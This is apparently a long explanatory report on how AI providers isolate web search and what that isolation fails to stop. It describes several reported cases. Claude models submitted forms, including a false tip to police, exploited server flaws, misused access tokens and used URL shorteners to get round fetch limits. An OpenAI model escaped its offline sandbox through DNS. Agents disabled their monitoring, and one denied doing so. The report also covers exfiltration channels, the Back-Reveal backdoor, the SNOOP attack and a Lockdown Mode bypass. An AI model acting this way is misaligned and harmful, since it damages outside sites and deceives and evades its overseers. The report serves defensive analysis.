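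A fixed list of addresses protects long secrets better than short ones. If the model can write freely in the address, it can send 600 bits in one request using 100 characters of Base64. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so sending it would take 11 requests with a list of 37 addresses, six with 1,024, or three with about a million. Somebody might notice 11 odd requests. But a whole-number discount between 1% and 100% contains under seven bits, so the model could send the manager's 18% in two requests with the 37-address list.

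Limiting the number of requests is more effective than shortening the list of addresses. Halving the number of requests halves the maximum amount of data that can leak, while halving the list removes only one bit from each request. Neither brings the leak to zero as long as the attacker can see which of several addresses was chosen.

### Answering without a live request

Cached search stops private data from leaving in a web request because it doesn't send one. If the model follows a hidden instruction to open `?terms=18-percent-2029`, the software finds no stored page at that address and returns nothing.

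This works only if the software never requests a missing page from the web. A live fetch would send the discount out immediately, and adding the address to a list for the crawler to visit overnight would send it out a few hours later.

OpenAI offers this protection in two forms, Lockdown Mode and the narrower offline web search. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode on February 13 for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On June 4, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to businesses that sign up online. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached content, so that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network" through browsing. Offline web search changes only how ChatGPT searches, and OpenAI turns it on by default in some regulated workspaces. Other workspaces can get it by asking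 OpenAI or by putting members in a Lockdown Mode role, which also applies Lockdown Mode's other restrictions.

| Feature | Offline web search alone | Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Live web pages in search | Off | Off |
| Images from the web | Usually unchanged | Off |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Usually unchanged, unless they depend on live search | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Usually unchanged | Off |
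| Downloading files for analysis | Usually unchanged | Off |
| Uploading files, memory, sharing a conversation | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Connected apps | Controlled separately | Restricted on personal accounts; administrators choose in managed workspaces |

In either mode, the manager could still upload the contract, ask about Tarn Castings and get an answer from stored pages, which may be old or incomplete. With offline web search alone, the discount could still leave through an image or an agent that browses the web on its own, if her workspace allows them. Lockdown Mode turns off features that seem unrelated to search, because each of them can send a request.

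Connected apps are the largest remaining gap. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* advises administrators to enable only apps they trust, and not to let ChatGPT write to an app if an outsider might see the result. If the manager's assistant could post to a portal that suppliers also read, it could publish the discount without using web search. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Users with personal accounts can switch the setting off for a single chat.

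OpenAI says Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks. Malicious instructions in an uploaded file or a cached page can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong.

TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that Check Point Research, a security company's research arm, soon found one of those unforeseen combinations and got around Lockdown Mode using ChatGPT's previews of HTML code. ChatGPT runs a preview in a sandbox and asks the user before contacting an outside server. It also blocked direct attempts to open new windows, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups. The researchers put another frame inside the preview to reach the browser's original pop-up function, then used it to open a window outside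 the sandbox that could send data out. Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the flaw was in the desktop app and that OpenAI fixed it on September 18, 2026.

The bypass didn't use web search, so it isn't evidence against cached search. It does show that blocking one way for data to leave a product doesn't protect the data if other ways remain open. In June, three months before OpenAI fixed the flaw, Willison (2026) approved of Lockdown Mode because fixed rules enforce it, and an attacker can't persuade them as they might an AI system. He added that its existence implied ChatGPT's default settings didn't protect robustly against a determined attacker.

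### A model that someone has trained to leak

In all of these attacks, a model that was not trained to steal data follows a stranger's instructions. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, studied an attack they call Back-Reveal, in which the model's maker has trained it to steal data. Back-Reveal mainly threatens organisations that download an open model and run it themselves, since a company like OpenAI or Anthropic trains its own.

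The attacker takes an open model, trains it further, and publishes it as a specialist assistant for, say, video streamers or people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's. The extra training includes 2,500 examples for each trigger. A trigger is a combination of one to five ordinary words from the field, such as "OBS" and "Twitch" for streamers. When a question contains all the trigger words, the model looks up what the system has stored about the user, encodes the details, and sends them to the attacker's server in a request that looks like a documentation search. The server sends back a relevant answer.

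Zhang and Pei built the attack into three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In every configuration, the models carried out the theft in at least 94% of triggered questions. With triggers of two or more words, they did so in no more than 0.3% of ordinary questions. Their scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested a model on everyday tasks would probably notice nothing.

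The attacker's server can also use its replies to get the tampered model to ask the user for more information. A filter is likely to flag a reply that openly asks for the user's internet provider and location. Zhang and Pei trained a second model to rewrite such requests as plain facts, for example that network speeds vary by provider and region, which prompt the tampered model to ask the user for those details. With the filters on, 81% to 87% of the rewritten replies got through, compared with 27% to 40% of the direct requests.

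They calculate that five turns of conversation could yield about 7.8 of the 10 facts in an invented user's profile if the user answers every follow-up question. The estimate falls to 2.6 if the conversation has only a 50% chance of staying on track at each turn. The formula printed in the paper gives lower figures for the cooperative user, between about 5.2 and 6.5 at the delivery rates they measured. The activation rates are more reliable, although they are based on requests that the model issued in a test environment with no network controls to block them.

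The filters failed because they inspect what comes back from a search, while the stolen data goes out in the request. A separate network wouldn't have helped either, since the request looks like the searches that the network exists to carry. Zhang and Pei name several limits that could:

- Restrict search and web tools to approved servers, with quotas on how much they send and on how random the text in an address may look.
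- Inspect outgoing requests for long opaque strings and for anything taken from the user's stored data.
- Keep the permission to read private memory apart from the permission to send network requests, so that using both in one task requires explicit approval.

They also say that systems that search only an offline collection of documents are less exposed. They didn't test any of these measures. The eBay experiment gives some support for the approved list, but inspection could miss a secret that has been split up, and quotas would slow a leak but not stop it. Keeping the two permissions apart is the most promising measure for the manager's case because it doesn't depend on recognising a disguised discount. Once her assistant had read the contract, the software would refuse live requests until she approved them, and the assistant could answer from stored pages in the meantime.

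## Who sees the queries when another company runs the search?

When an AI provider uses another company's search service, the crawler and its risks move to that company's network, but the company gets a record of what the provider's users look up. Some search vendors also handle requests for particular pages. Microsoft lets customers of Web IQ, its search service for AI applications, request single web addresses, but forbids them to request pages that the general public can't open.

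One query on its own is usually dull. Suppose the purchasing manager's assistant sends four in ten minutes:

- "Tarn Castings late deliveries"
- "cast pump housings alternative suppliers"
- "exclusive supply agreement ending 2029 early termination"
- "Tarn Castings competitors"

None of the queries includes the manager's name, her employer's name or the 18% discount. Together, they suggest that a company buys pump housings from Tarn Castings under an exclusive contract until 2029 and may want to leave early. The contract forbids either side from disclosing the exclusivity or its end date, but the search vendor can now infer both. If only three of Tarn Castings' customers buy pump housings, anyone who knows the trade can narrow the company down to those three.

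The inference depends on linking the queries. The second and third don't contain the supplier's name, so without a shared account or session number the vendor couldn't pick them out from millions of others. Removing the user's name therefore achieves little if the vendor can still tell that all four came from one person.

Microsoft's documentation describes similar cases. When a user tells Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, that her company may acquire a firm called Fabrikam, Copilot sends Bing the queries "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". These omit the word "acquisition", and many people other than buyers might search for the same things. Another example reveals more. A user asks what a coworker decided about shipping a product, and Copilot sends Bing the coworker's name followed by "decision about shipping Contoso product". The web has nothing relevant,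 so the user gains nothing from the disclosure. Copilot can also put the theme of an internal strategy document in a query, although it doesn't send the document itself.

### What the companies promise

Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* exclude "any use of Bing within a Product" from its Data Protection Addendum, not just use through Azure. Microsoft acts as a controller for queries sent to Bing. Under European law, a controller decides for itself why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles it on a customer's instructions.

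| Service | What the search side receives | Storage | What stops applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A short query, without user or tenant (customer organisation) identifiers | No period given | Data protection addendum, HIPAA compliance (US health privacy), EU Data Boundary |
| Copilot Studio | A short query, without tenant identifier or cookies | Bing logs the query; no period given | Data protection addendum |
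| Grounding with Bing in Microsoft Foundry | The query, search settings and a resource key | Left to Microsoft's general privacy statement | Data protection addendum, Azure's compliance and geographic boundary, extra government-cloud commitments |
| Grounding with Google Search | Prompt and context; Google also stores the answer | 30 days | Zero data retention |
| Google's Web Grounding for Enterprise | A request to a smaller web index | Google does not log customer data | Zero data retention remains available |

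The resource key in the Foundry row could identify the manager's employer to Bing, although Bing's records would not name her. A company using Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI agents, can create its own Bing resource, and its employees' queries may then all arrive under the same key. Microsoft says that the key is used only for billing and rate limits and that Bing receives no information about the end user. But Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) permit more than the documentation describes, including the collection of end users' IP addresses. A private network doesn't help, because Microsoft warns that its web search tools act as public endpoints even in projects that customers have otherwise closed off.

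Microsoft's promises about using the queries differ between products. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, it promises not to use them to improve Bing, build advertising profiles or train generative AI models. Microsoft says in its Copilot Studio documentation that Bing does use the queries to improve search. But Microsoft's *Copilot Studio product terms update for Bing query data* (2026) promises that, from February 2026, Bing won't do this for people who sign in with Entra ID, Microsoft's login system for organisations. The documentation may be out of date, or it may describe agents that people use without that login. Microsoft also argues in the documentation that queries without identifiers can't single out an organisation. The Tarn Castings queries seem to be a counterexample, because their wording contains the identifying details.

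Microsoft's retention period for queries has also become harder to find. *Bing revises its data retention policy* (Duong, 2026) reports that Microsoft's privacy statement no longer includes a promise to delete IP addresses from stored searches after six months and session identifiers after 18 months. In its change log, Microsoft dates the removal to March 2026 and refers readers to product documentation for the periods. For people who sign in to Bing, Microsoft plans to keep search data for up to five years, after removing sensitive information. That plan may not cover queries from AI assistants.

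Google specifies how long it keeps data, but it keeps more of it. According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention*, Google stores the prompt, any context the customer provides and the generated answer, and may use them to debug and test the systems behind the feature. Customers cannot turn this off. If the manager pastes in the contract, Google stores the discount for a month, even if the search query contains only "Tarn Castings". Google also runs the model, so no second company is involved, but in-house search can leave a fuller record than an outside vendor would receive.

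For customers who can't accept this storage, Google recommends its enterprise version. Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise* describes the enterprise index as a subset of what Google Search offers, meant for industries such as finance and healthcare. Customers can also choose an outside vendor, Parallel, which receives queries that Google has rewritten from the user's prompt. Parallel offers zero data retention only to customers who subscribe through Google Cloud's marketplace.

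Anthropic lists Brave as a subprocessor, a company that processes data on its behalf. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* says that contracts often give customers about 30 days to object when a provider adds a company to such a list. But in the standard terms for its search API, Brave denies being a processor of personal data in search queries. It accepts a processor's duties only if a regulator or court decides that a query contained personal data and that Brave was processing it for someone else. Anthropic may have negotiated stricter terms. If it hasn't, its customers may have less protection than they would expect from a listed subprocessor.

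OpenAI removes account details from queries, but customers may not be able to learn from its list of data processors when it adds a search vendor. Other AI companies send more of the user's context. Windsurf, a coding assistant, tells users in a notice quoted by ConductAtlas that its queries to Bing may be based on their past conversations and code.

### What the choice of pages reveals

The terms for Web IQ require customers to report to Microsoft within 15 minutes of each search. The report must include a session number and list which results the application used and which of those the user acted on. A customer that doesn't report is in material breach unless Microsoft grants a waiver. The session number could link the manager's four queries even if nothing else did, and Microsoft also learns from the reports which results she acted on.

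In a November 2026 experiment, Liang, Deng and colleagues built SNOOP, an attack that reconstructs a user's question from the links an agent follows (*Actions Speak Louder than Words*, 2026). The attacker adds a reference link to a page the agent will read. The link leads to the attacker's site, which offers several references on different topics. When the agent opens one, the next page divides that topic into narrower ones.

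In the paper's example, a user asks why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 among children. The agent first chooses "Biological Mechanisms" over "Clinical Outcomes", then "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis". The attacker never sees the question, but learns from these choices which part of it the agent is working on. Each choice between two topics gives the attacker at most one bit of information. In a separate test with four links, the agent produced a usable signal in 98.7% of trials, and the attacker then identified the right topic 93.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

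The full experiment covered four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, and three underlying models. It used 500 questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and 378 conversation turns from 26 invented users. The researchers scored the reconstructions with F1, which combines the share of the attacker's guesses that are correct with the share of the true details the attacker finds, and has a maximum of 1. SNOOP averaged 0.89 for the ideas in a question and 0.80 for a user's profile, with about six rounds of links per question. Four existing defences changed those scores by less than 0.03, because the agent never sends private text that a filter could detect.

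SNOOP measures what a hostile website can learn, so its scores don't transfer directly to a search vendor. The attacker designs the links to separate one topic from another, and the experiment assumes the agent has already found the planted link. Ordinary search results would probably separate topics less clearly. But a vendor starts with the query itself, which the attacker in SNOOP has to reconstruct. If Web IQ returns ten results and the manager opens one, her choice adds at most log2(10), or about 3.3, bits to what Microsoft already has.

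Liang and colleagues also tested a defence in which the software downloads a fixed number of resources without regard to the user's private context, and the agent then chooses among the local copies. This reduced both scores to 0.39 without extra model runs. That still isn't negligible, and a search vendor would still see the query that produced the list of results. Adding decoy searches might hide the real one, but it could well break the terms of Grounding with Bing, whose customers agree not to request more than the minimum data their product needs.

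### Changing the query or hiding the sender

Rewriting a query can remove names, amounts and dates before a vendor sees them. Most assistants already rewrite what the user typed, but mainly to get better results. This rewriting can add private details, as in ChatGPT's search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco.

In a more private arrangement, a model that receives the manager's request but not the contract would write the queries. That model couldn't reveal the discount because it wouldn't have that information. It might also search less well, since its input wouldn't show that the contract was exclusive or that 2029 mattered. It would still have to send the name "Tarn Castings", because a search engine can't find information about a supplier's reputation without the supplier's name.

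Software can also check what goes into each query without relying on the model's judgement. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called GAAP that stores each private fact under a name and tracks where the agent uses it. If the manager stored the discount in GAAP and the agent put it in a query, GAAP would pause to ask her whether the search vendor may receive it, then save her answer for that fact and vendor. GAAP also tracks facts that an outside service has received and later returns, so the agent can't accidentally pass them to another company without a check.

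GAAP blocked every attack in the researchers' tests and reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by up to 10%. But it treats the user's prompt as public, so it wouldn't protect anything the manager typed there. She would have to refer to the contract by name instead of pasting it in. The researchers designed GAAP for many kinds of personal assistants, and web search is only one place where it might help.

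A relay hides who sent a query. The provider is already a simple relay when its own servers contact the vendor, because the vendor sees the provider's IP address instead of the manager's. For stronger protection, the sender can encrypt the query so that only the vendor can read it, then send it through an independent company. That company knows who sent the query but can't read it, so it and the vendor would have to combine their records to link the query to its sender.

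In the Tarn Castings example, a relay would mainly protect the two queries that don't name the supplier. Without a shared key or session number, the vendor couldn't easily connect the search for pump housings with the search for late deliveries. The vendor could still easily connect the two queries that name Tarn Castings, especially if few other people searched for the company that day.

Contracts can also limit what a provider hides from the search company. Customers of Grounding with Bing may not "obscure or alter the source of queries" from their product. A provider can presumably still withhold its users' names, but Microsoft could object if the provider used a relay to hide which product sent a query.

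Encryption also leaves the timing and size of messages visible to anyone who carries them. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that someone watching the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent could often identify the agent and what it was doing, and could infer the user's broad type of occupation. That experiment didn't involve search relays, but a relay company would have a similar view of the traffic it carried.

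The provider can keep the index on its own systems so that no outside search company receives the query. Amazon does this for Bedrock, and OpenAI does it in Lockdown Mode, which keeps browsing requests inside its network. The provider still receives the query, and the user has to trust its rules on storage.

### Searching with an encrypted query

Cryptographic private search hides the words of a query even from the company that answers it. Tiptoe, a 2023 system, does this by having the search server calculate with encrypted numbers. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (2026) rates Tiptoe's privacy guarantees as the strongest of the systems it compares.

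Tiptoe relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Pages on similar subjects have similar lists. To score a page against a query, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the query is (3, 1) and two pages are (2, 0) and (1, 2):

- First page: 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6
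- Second page: 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5

The first page is the better match. Some forms of encryption let a server add encrypted numbers, and multiply them by ordinary ones, without decrypting anything. The provider's software can therefore encrypt the 3 and the 1 and send them to the vendor. The vendor knows the numbers for its own pages, so it can calculate an encrypted 6 and an encrypted 5 and send them back. Only the provider's software can decrypt the scores.

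The vendor could still learn about a query from which pages it had to score. Search systems often save work by grouping pages into clusters by subject and scoring only the cluster closest to the query. If the query went to a cluster about metal foundries, the vendor would know its subject without reading it. Tiptoe prevents this by making the server compute over the whole collection for every query.

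That means each query takes a lot of computation. In a hypothetical collection of 100 million pages, with 200 numbers per page, one query would take 20 billion multiplications. Scoring a single cluster of 10,000 pages would take two million, or one ten-thousandth as many. An assistant often sends several queries to answer one question, and each would need another pass through the whole collection. Tiptoe does some of the work in advance, but the multiplications for each query can't start until that query arrives. The provider's software needs extra data, called a hint, to decode the results. The hint depends only on the collection, so the two sides can exchange it before anyone types a query.

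Other systems in the benchmark score only the relevant cluster, which takes far less computation but reveals which cluster the query belongs to. One of them also lets the customer check the server's arithmetic with Freivalds' algorithm. The customer multiplies both the original numbers and the claimed result by a random list of numbers and compares the two. This is much quicker than repeating the calculation, and a false result almost always fails the test. Tiptoe's users might want a similar check, since encryption alone doesn't stop a server from returning made-up scores.

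A system like Tiptoe would hide even the words "Tarn Castings" in the manager's query from the search vendor. The AI provider would still see them, because its software encrypts the query.

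## Can it keep a model from acting on other people's websites?

Separation doesn't protect the websites that a search service visits, because live search needs a connection to them. A model can use that connection to submit a form or exploit a flaw on someone else's server without harming the provider's own network. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several such cases in 2026. Both companies then cut off their models' access to the live web for some internal work, but not for customers.

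### Reading a page and submitting a form

Reading a page and submitting a form look much the same on the network. In both cases, the page fetcher connects to a web server, sends a short message and waits for the reply. The message begins with a method, usually GET to request a page or POST to send data, such as the contents of a form. A firewall that lets the fetcher reach any public website lets it send either kind of message. Web traffic is also encrypted, so a firewall along the route normally can't read the method.

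Suppose the purchasing manager asks her assistant how soon other foundries could deliver pump housings. One foundry publishes its delivery times, but another has only a form for requesting a quote. An assistant with a full browser could fill in and submit the form, giving her company's name and the quantities from the contract. That foundry would start work on an enquiry that nobody meant to make, and Tarn Castings might hear about it. This could happen without an attacker, because submitting the form would be a plausible step towards an answer, over a connection that the assistant needed anyway.

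A provider can reduce the danger with a fetcher that sends only GET requests and doesn't run a page's scripts. It can't submit most forms. By convention a GET request changes nothing on the server, but some websites' programmers ignore the convention. Google Forms, which the attack on Superhuman exploited, is one example. A badly written script on the server may run part of an address as a command. OpenAI's link check should stop many of these requests as well as leaks.

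Many assistants can now do more than fetch pages. An agent that operates a browser can click, type and submit forms, and an agent that runs code can write its own requests. Buying search from a vendor doesn't prevent actions on websites if the vendor opens pages at the model's request, because the website then receives the same request from the vendor's network.

### Claude on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes a series of these actions. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so the individual cases are hard for outsiders to check.

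In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In one example from the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Claude Mythos Preview got an error while using a scientific analysis tool hosted by a university, found a vulnerability in one of the tool's scripts, and used it to run commands on the university's server.

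Claude also submitted sensitive forms. In July, during an automated test, it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide, claiming to "recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Claude's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content but didn't mention forms. The Tribune reports that a spam flag kept the tip from going further. The police said Anthropic told them about it in the week of the October report, at least two months after Claude sent it.

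In other cases, the instructions were clearer but still didn't help. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form although it had been told to stop just before submitting. In another test, an unreleased research model was asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form. According to Mint, this happened several times in the same evaluation.

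Restrictions on data didn't always hold either. Testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to identify the location in a photograph. The model tried to narrow down the location with a local government's property map, but had only a limited ability to click through web pages. It found access tokens in the website's settings file and used them to request the map data directly from the server.

Finally, Claude used URL shorteners, which create short addresses that redirect to longer ones, to get around limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic gives few details of how this worked. But redirects also defeated the address checks at Microsoft and OpenAI, and any limit based only on the address as written is open to the same bypass, whether by an outsider or by the model itself.

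Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported on July 30 and September 9. In the July 30 incidents, Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during security tests. Mint reports that the models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a misunderstanding involving an evaluation partner left them connected to the public web. In one incident, an unreleased model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was a real organisation. Anthropic called this encouraging but wanted more testing before relying on it.

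As far as Anthropic knows, none of the October cases involved customers' data or its own internal systems. A provider that judged its search service only by whether its own systems stayed safe would therefore have counted none of these cases as failures. An expert interviewed by Reuters and cited by Mint suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they haven't detected or disclosed.

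### Anthropic's cutoff

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by disabling live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to the Tribune, the restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company has also moved some public evaluations offline and stopped using others. IANS reports that the disclosures prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

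The cutoff applies to evaluations, but the October report also covers Anthropic's own use of Claude. An employee who asks Claude to research something may still need the live web. For that work, Anthropic depends on its other changes. It is removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around the limits of their tools. It is also extending its alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, from coding to web search and computer use. Anthropic says alignment training alone may not be enough.

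It has also updated its web tools to detect and block potentially unsafe behaviour. When Anthropic tested them against the reported cases, they blocked every one. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the engineers presumably knew about the cases when they built the tools. Even a fair sample of that kind says little about rarer failures. If a tool misses a share m of unsafe requests, the probability that it blocks all of n cases is

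(1 − m)^n.

Suppose the test had 20 unsafe requests, a number invented for illustration. A tool that misses 14% of unsafe requests would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score, since 0.86^20 is roughly 0.05. A perfect score therefore can't rule out a miss rate that high.

### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI removed the live web from the training of its most capable models. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, calls the replacement an "offline world", an indexed, stored copy of part of the web in which models can still learn to search and browse. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* says OpenAI also uses simulated internet environments.

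Models probably need the simulations to learn to do more than read. A stored page is a static copy with no server behind its "submit" button, so a model can't use it to practise filling in forms and getting replies. A simulated website can accept a form and reply without sending anything to a real organisation, such as a police department.

According to Engadget, OpenAI's agents may use browsers, tools for operating a computer, and environments for running code, all without a connection to the live internet. They may communicate only with agents they are authorised to contact. Everything else is off limits, which must include other agents' sandboxes and OpenAI's own infrastructure as well as the live web. A list of permitted resources is safer here than a list of forbidden actions. Anthropic's testers had forbidden Claude to create accounts, but they hadn't anticipated that it would send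 a tip to the police. In an offline environment, such a message couldn't reach the police even if nobody had anticipated it.

OpenAI is keeping its rule against live internet access in frontier training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026). The company says it enforces the rule with sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud restrictions that cut the entire cluster of machines off from the internet. It intends to lift the rule only when better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget notes that it hasn't said what those safeguards would look like.

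These rules cover training and testing, not the public's use of ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI draws this distinction at the start of its October post, noting that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. It says only that training and "most evaluation" can do without the internet, so some tests may still use it.

During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet be confident in the model's alignment. After release, as the model gains wider access, alignment and controls in the surrounding software become more important. OpenAI also monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. When a customer uses live search, an outside website's protection depends on the model's training and the checks in its tools. The customer can remove the live connection, for example with Lockdown Mode, but website owners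 have no say in this.

### Did the offline world come before September 20?

On September 20, a model in training at OpenAI found a way onto the internet. News reports differ on whether OpenAI built the offline world before or after this. The New Indian Express presents it as a plan that followed the incident. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says that OpenAI "has begun cutting off internet access" in response to earlier incidents, which would make the offline world a remedy for the September escape.

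OpenAI's own statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, contradicts this. It says that the model found "a way outside of this offline world", so the model escaped an offline environment that already existed. OpenAI had also paused work in its research clusters by frontier models that could run code, immediately after the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) reports that the company was already restricting internet access and building more isolated sandboxes. Even Business Standard says the September environment was supposed to be free of the internet.

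After September 20, OpenAI paused frontier training for 11 days, strengthened the containment and resumed on October 1. It explained the approach publicly three weeks later, which probably accounts for the confusion. (IANS dates the incident to September 2, apparently by mistake.)

### How the model got out

OpenAI had blocked the model's direct requests to search engines. But Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that the company had not filtered requests from the model's sandbox to the Domain Name System (DNS), the service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. The model used this gap to send questions to a public chatbot and receive answers.

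Clubic, relying on the technology site Notebookcheck's reading of OpenAI's incident report, says staff received a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply. A reviewer picked it up three minutes later, but the model continued its task for nearly two and a half hours before somebody stopped it manually.

OpenAI had adopted a stricter limit in August. SecurityWeek reports that staff had to pause the activity if they couldn't prove a high-priority alert false within 30 minutes. If the rule applied to this run, the shutdown came about two hours late. OpenAI later abandoned plans to resume that model's training.

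A faster shutdown would have shortened the incident but not prevented it. Monitoring can limit an attack that develops over hours or days, as the one on Hugging Face did. But a model can submit a form with a single request, so an alert 12 minutes later comes too late to stop it.

The September escape is best understood as a design failure. OpenAI had provided an offline substitute for search and blocked the obvious route to real search, but a supporting service still accepted messages that could travel outside. Isolating the search tool made no difference because the model didn't need it to get out.

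### What a reliable boundary needs

Computer security has had a standard for this kind of check since the early 1970s. A reference monitor is the part of a system that decides whether a program may use a resource. It must meet three requirements:

- It checks every attempt to use the resource, with no way around it.
- The programs it controls can't tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works.

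OpenAI's September environment did not check every path. The July breach had a similar cause. Agents got out through an internal service that could reach the internet to download software packages. An ordinary computing cluster has many such services, for installing software, looking up names, keeping logs and checking passwords. After July, OpenAI reduced these connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Its red-team agents, which it uses to attack its defences, later found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining connections, according to Business Standard.

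A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the risk adds up. Suppose a sandbox can contact k supporting services, and each has an independent probability p of containing a usable route to the internet. The probability of at least one route is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 5% and there are 12 services, the chance that at least one has a flaw is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Perfecting the search tool doesn't change that figure, because the search tool isn't one of the 12. Removing nine of the services reduces it to about 14%. A persistent agent can try every service in turn, so it needs only one to have a flaw. Given what the red team found, 5% may be far too low for a capable attacker.

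In early October, two agents at OpenAI weakened the company's monitoring during internal programming tasks. Clubic reports that one, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, disabled alerts to the security team, and that the other, running on GPT-6 Astra, removed its monitoring module and then denied it. OpenAI found that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. Neither case involved an escape to the internet, but both show why a check on an agent should run outside the agent's sandbox, where the agent has no permission to change the check's code or settings.

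Whether people can verify a check depends largely on what it has to decide. Engineers can test a rule like "this machine can't send messages to the internet" from each machine and for each service. A rule like "this model may use the internet but not misuse it" requires a judgement about every request, because the software would have to distinguish a harmless contact-form message from a tip to the police, and a normal request for map data from one using a token that the model had no permission to use. The table compares four ways of protecting outside websites.

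| Control | Does it cover every path? | Can the model tamper with it? | Can people verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model what not to do | Only the actions its authors thought of | The model may simply not follow it | The wording, yes; its effect on the model, no |
| A fetcher that sends only GET requests | Only if the model has no other way out | Not if it runs outside the sandbox | Mostly, but it can't control what a website does with a GET |
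| Software that blocks suspicious requests | Only the tools it monitors | Not if agents can't change its code or settings | Poorly, because it has to judge each request |
| No connection to the live internet | Only if every supporting service is closed too | Not if agents can't change the network | The rule is simple, but the systems enforcing it are large |

Cutting the connection does best on this comparison but still falls short of the old standard. The virtual machines, network equipment and cloud settings that enforce its one-sentence rule contain far more code than anyone could check line by line.

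The manager can't always go offline, because she may need this week's news about Tarn Castings. Her provider could still send every outside request through a single gateway that the model can't alter. That would have to include name lookups and requests from any code the model runs. The gateway could pass GET requests for addresses that a crawler has already recorded, and hold everything else until she approves it.

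If the assistant then filled in the second foundry's quote form, the gateway would show the manager the completed form and wait for her approval. Instructing the model to ask first would be weaker protection, as Haiku 4.5 showed when it submitted a form it should have left unsent. The gateway would still depend on the manager reading what she approves. If it interrupted her for every form and unfamiliar address, she might start approving them without looking.

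## Why do harmful instructions in search results still get through?

A search service has to bring outside text to the model, so separation can't block the text of a web page without also blocking the information the model searched for. If Tarn Castings' website has one sentence about delivery times and another instructing AI assistants to praise the company, both get through because both are plain text of a permitted length.

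The model then has to tell the developer's instructions apart from the material it reads. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes the model's input as a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), with no built-in mark to separate the two. A developer can put labels around a page's text, but the labels are also tokens, and they help only if the model has been trained to respect them. In the eBay team's experiment, labelling the page as untrusted made no difference.

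### Why a filter can't remove every instruction

Ordinary web pages often contain instructions. A foundry might ask visitors to its site to email their drawings and part numbers to the sales office. An AI assistant needs to follow that instruction if a purchasing manager has asked it to get a quote, but doing so would reveal her plans if she has asked only about the foundry's reputation. A filter that checks only the wording will treat both cases the same way and get one of them wrong.

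Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, make the general argument. Their example is a command to delete a particular file, which could be part of a clean-up that the user requested or an attempt to destroy data. A defence that can distinguish the two has to check four things:

- The agent is pursuing a goal that the user authorised.
- Each action serves that goal.
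- The instruction came from someone entitled to give it.
- Information goes only where the rules allow.

The third check is especially difficult because it requires working out which part of the input led the model to act, and a developer can only infer that from the neural network's behaviour. Siu and colleagues treat perfect versions of these checks as ideals that may never exist in practice.

A cruder filter discards any page that looks suspicious, along with whatever the user needed from it. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test of one such detector, PromptGuard. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked most of the injections, but the agent it protected finished only about 16% of the users' tasks.

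### How harmful text gets into the results

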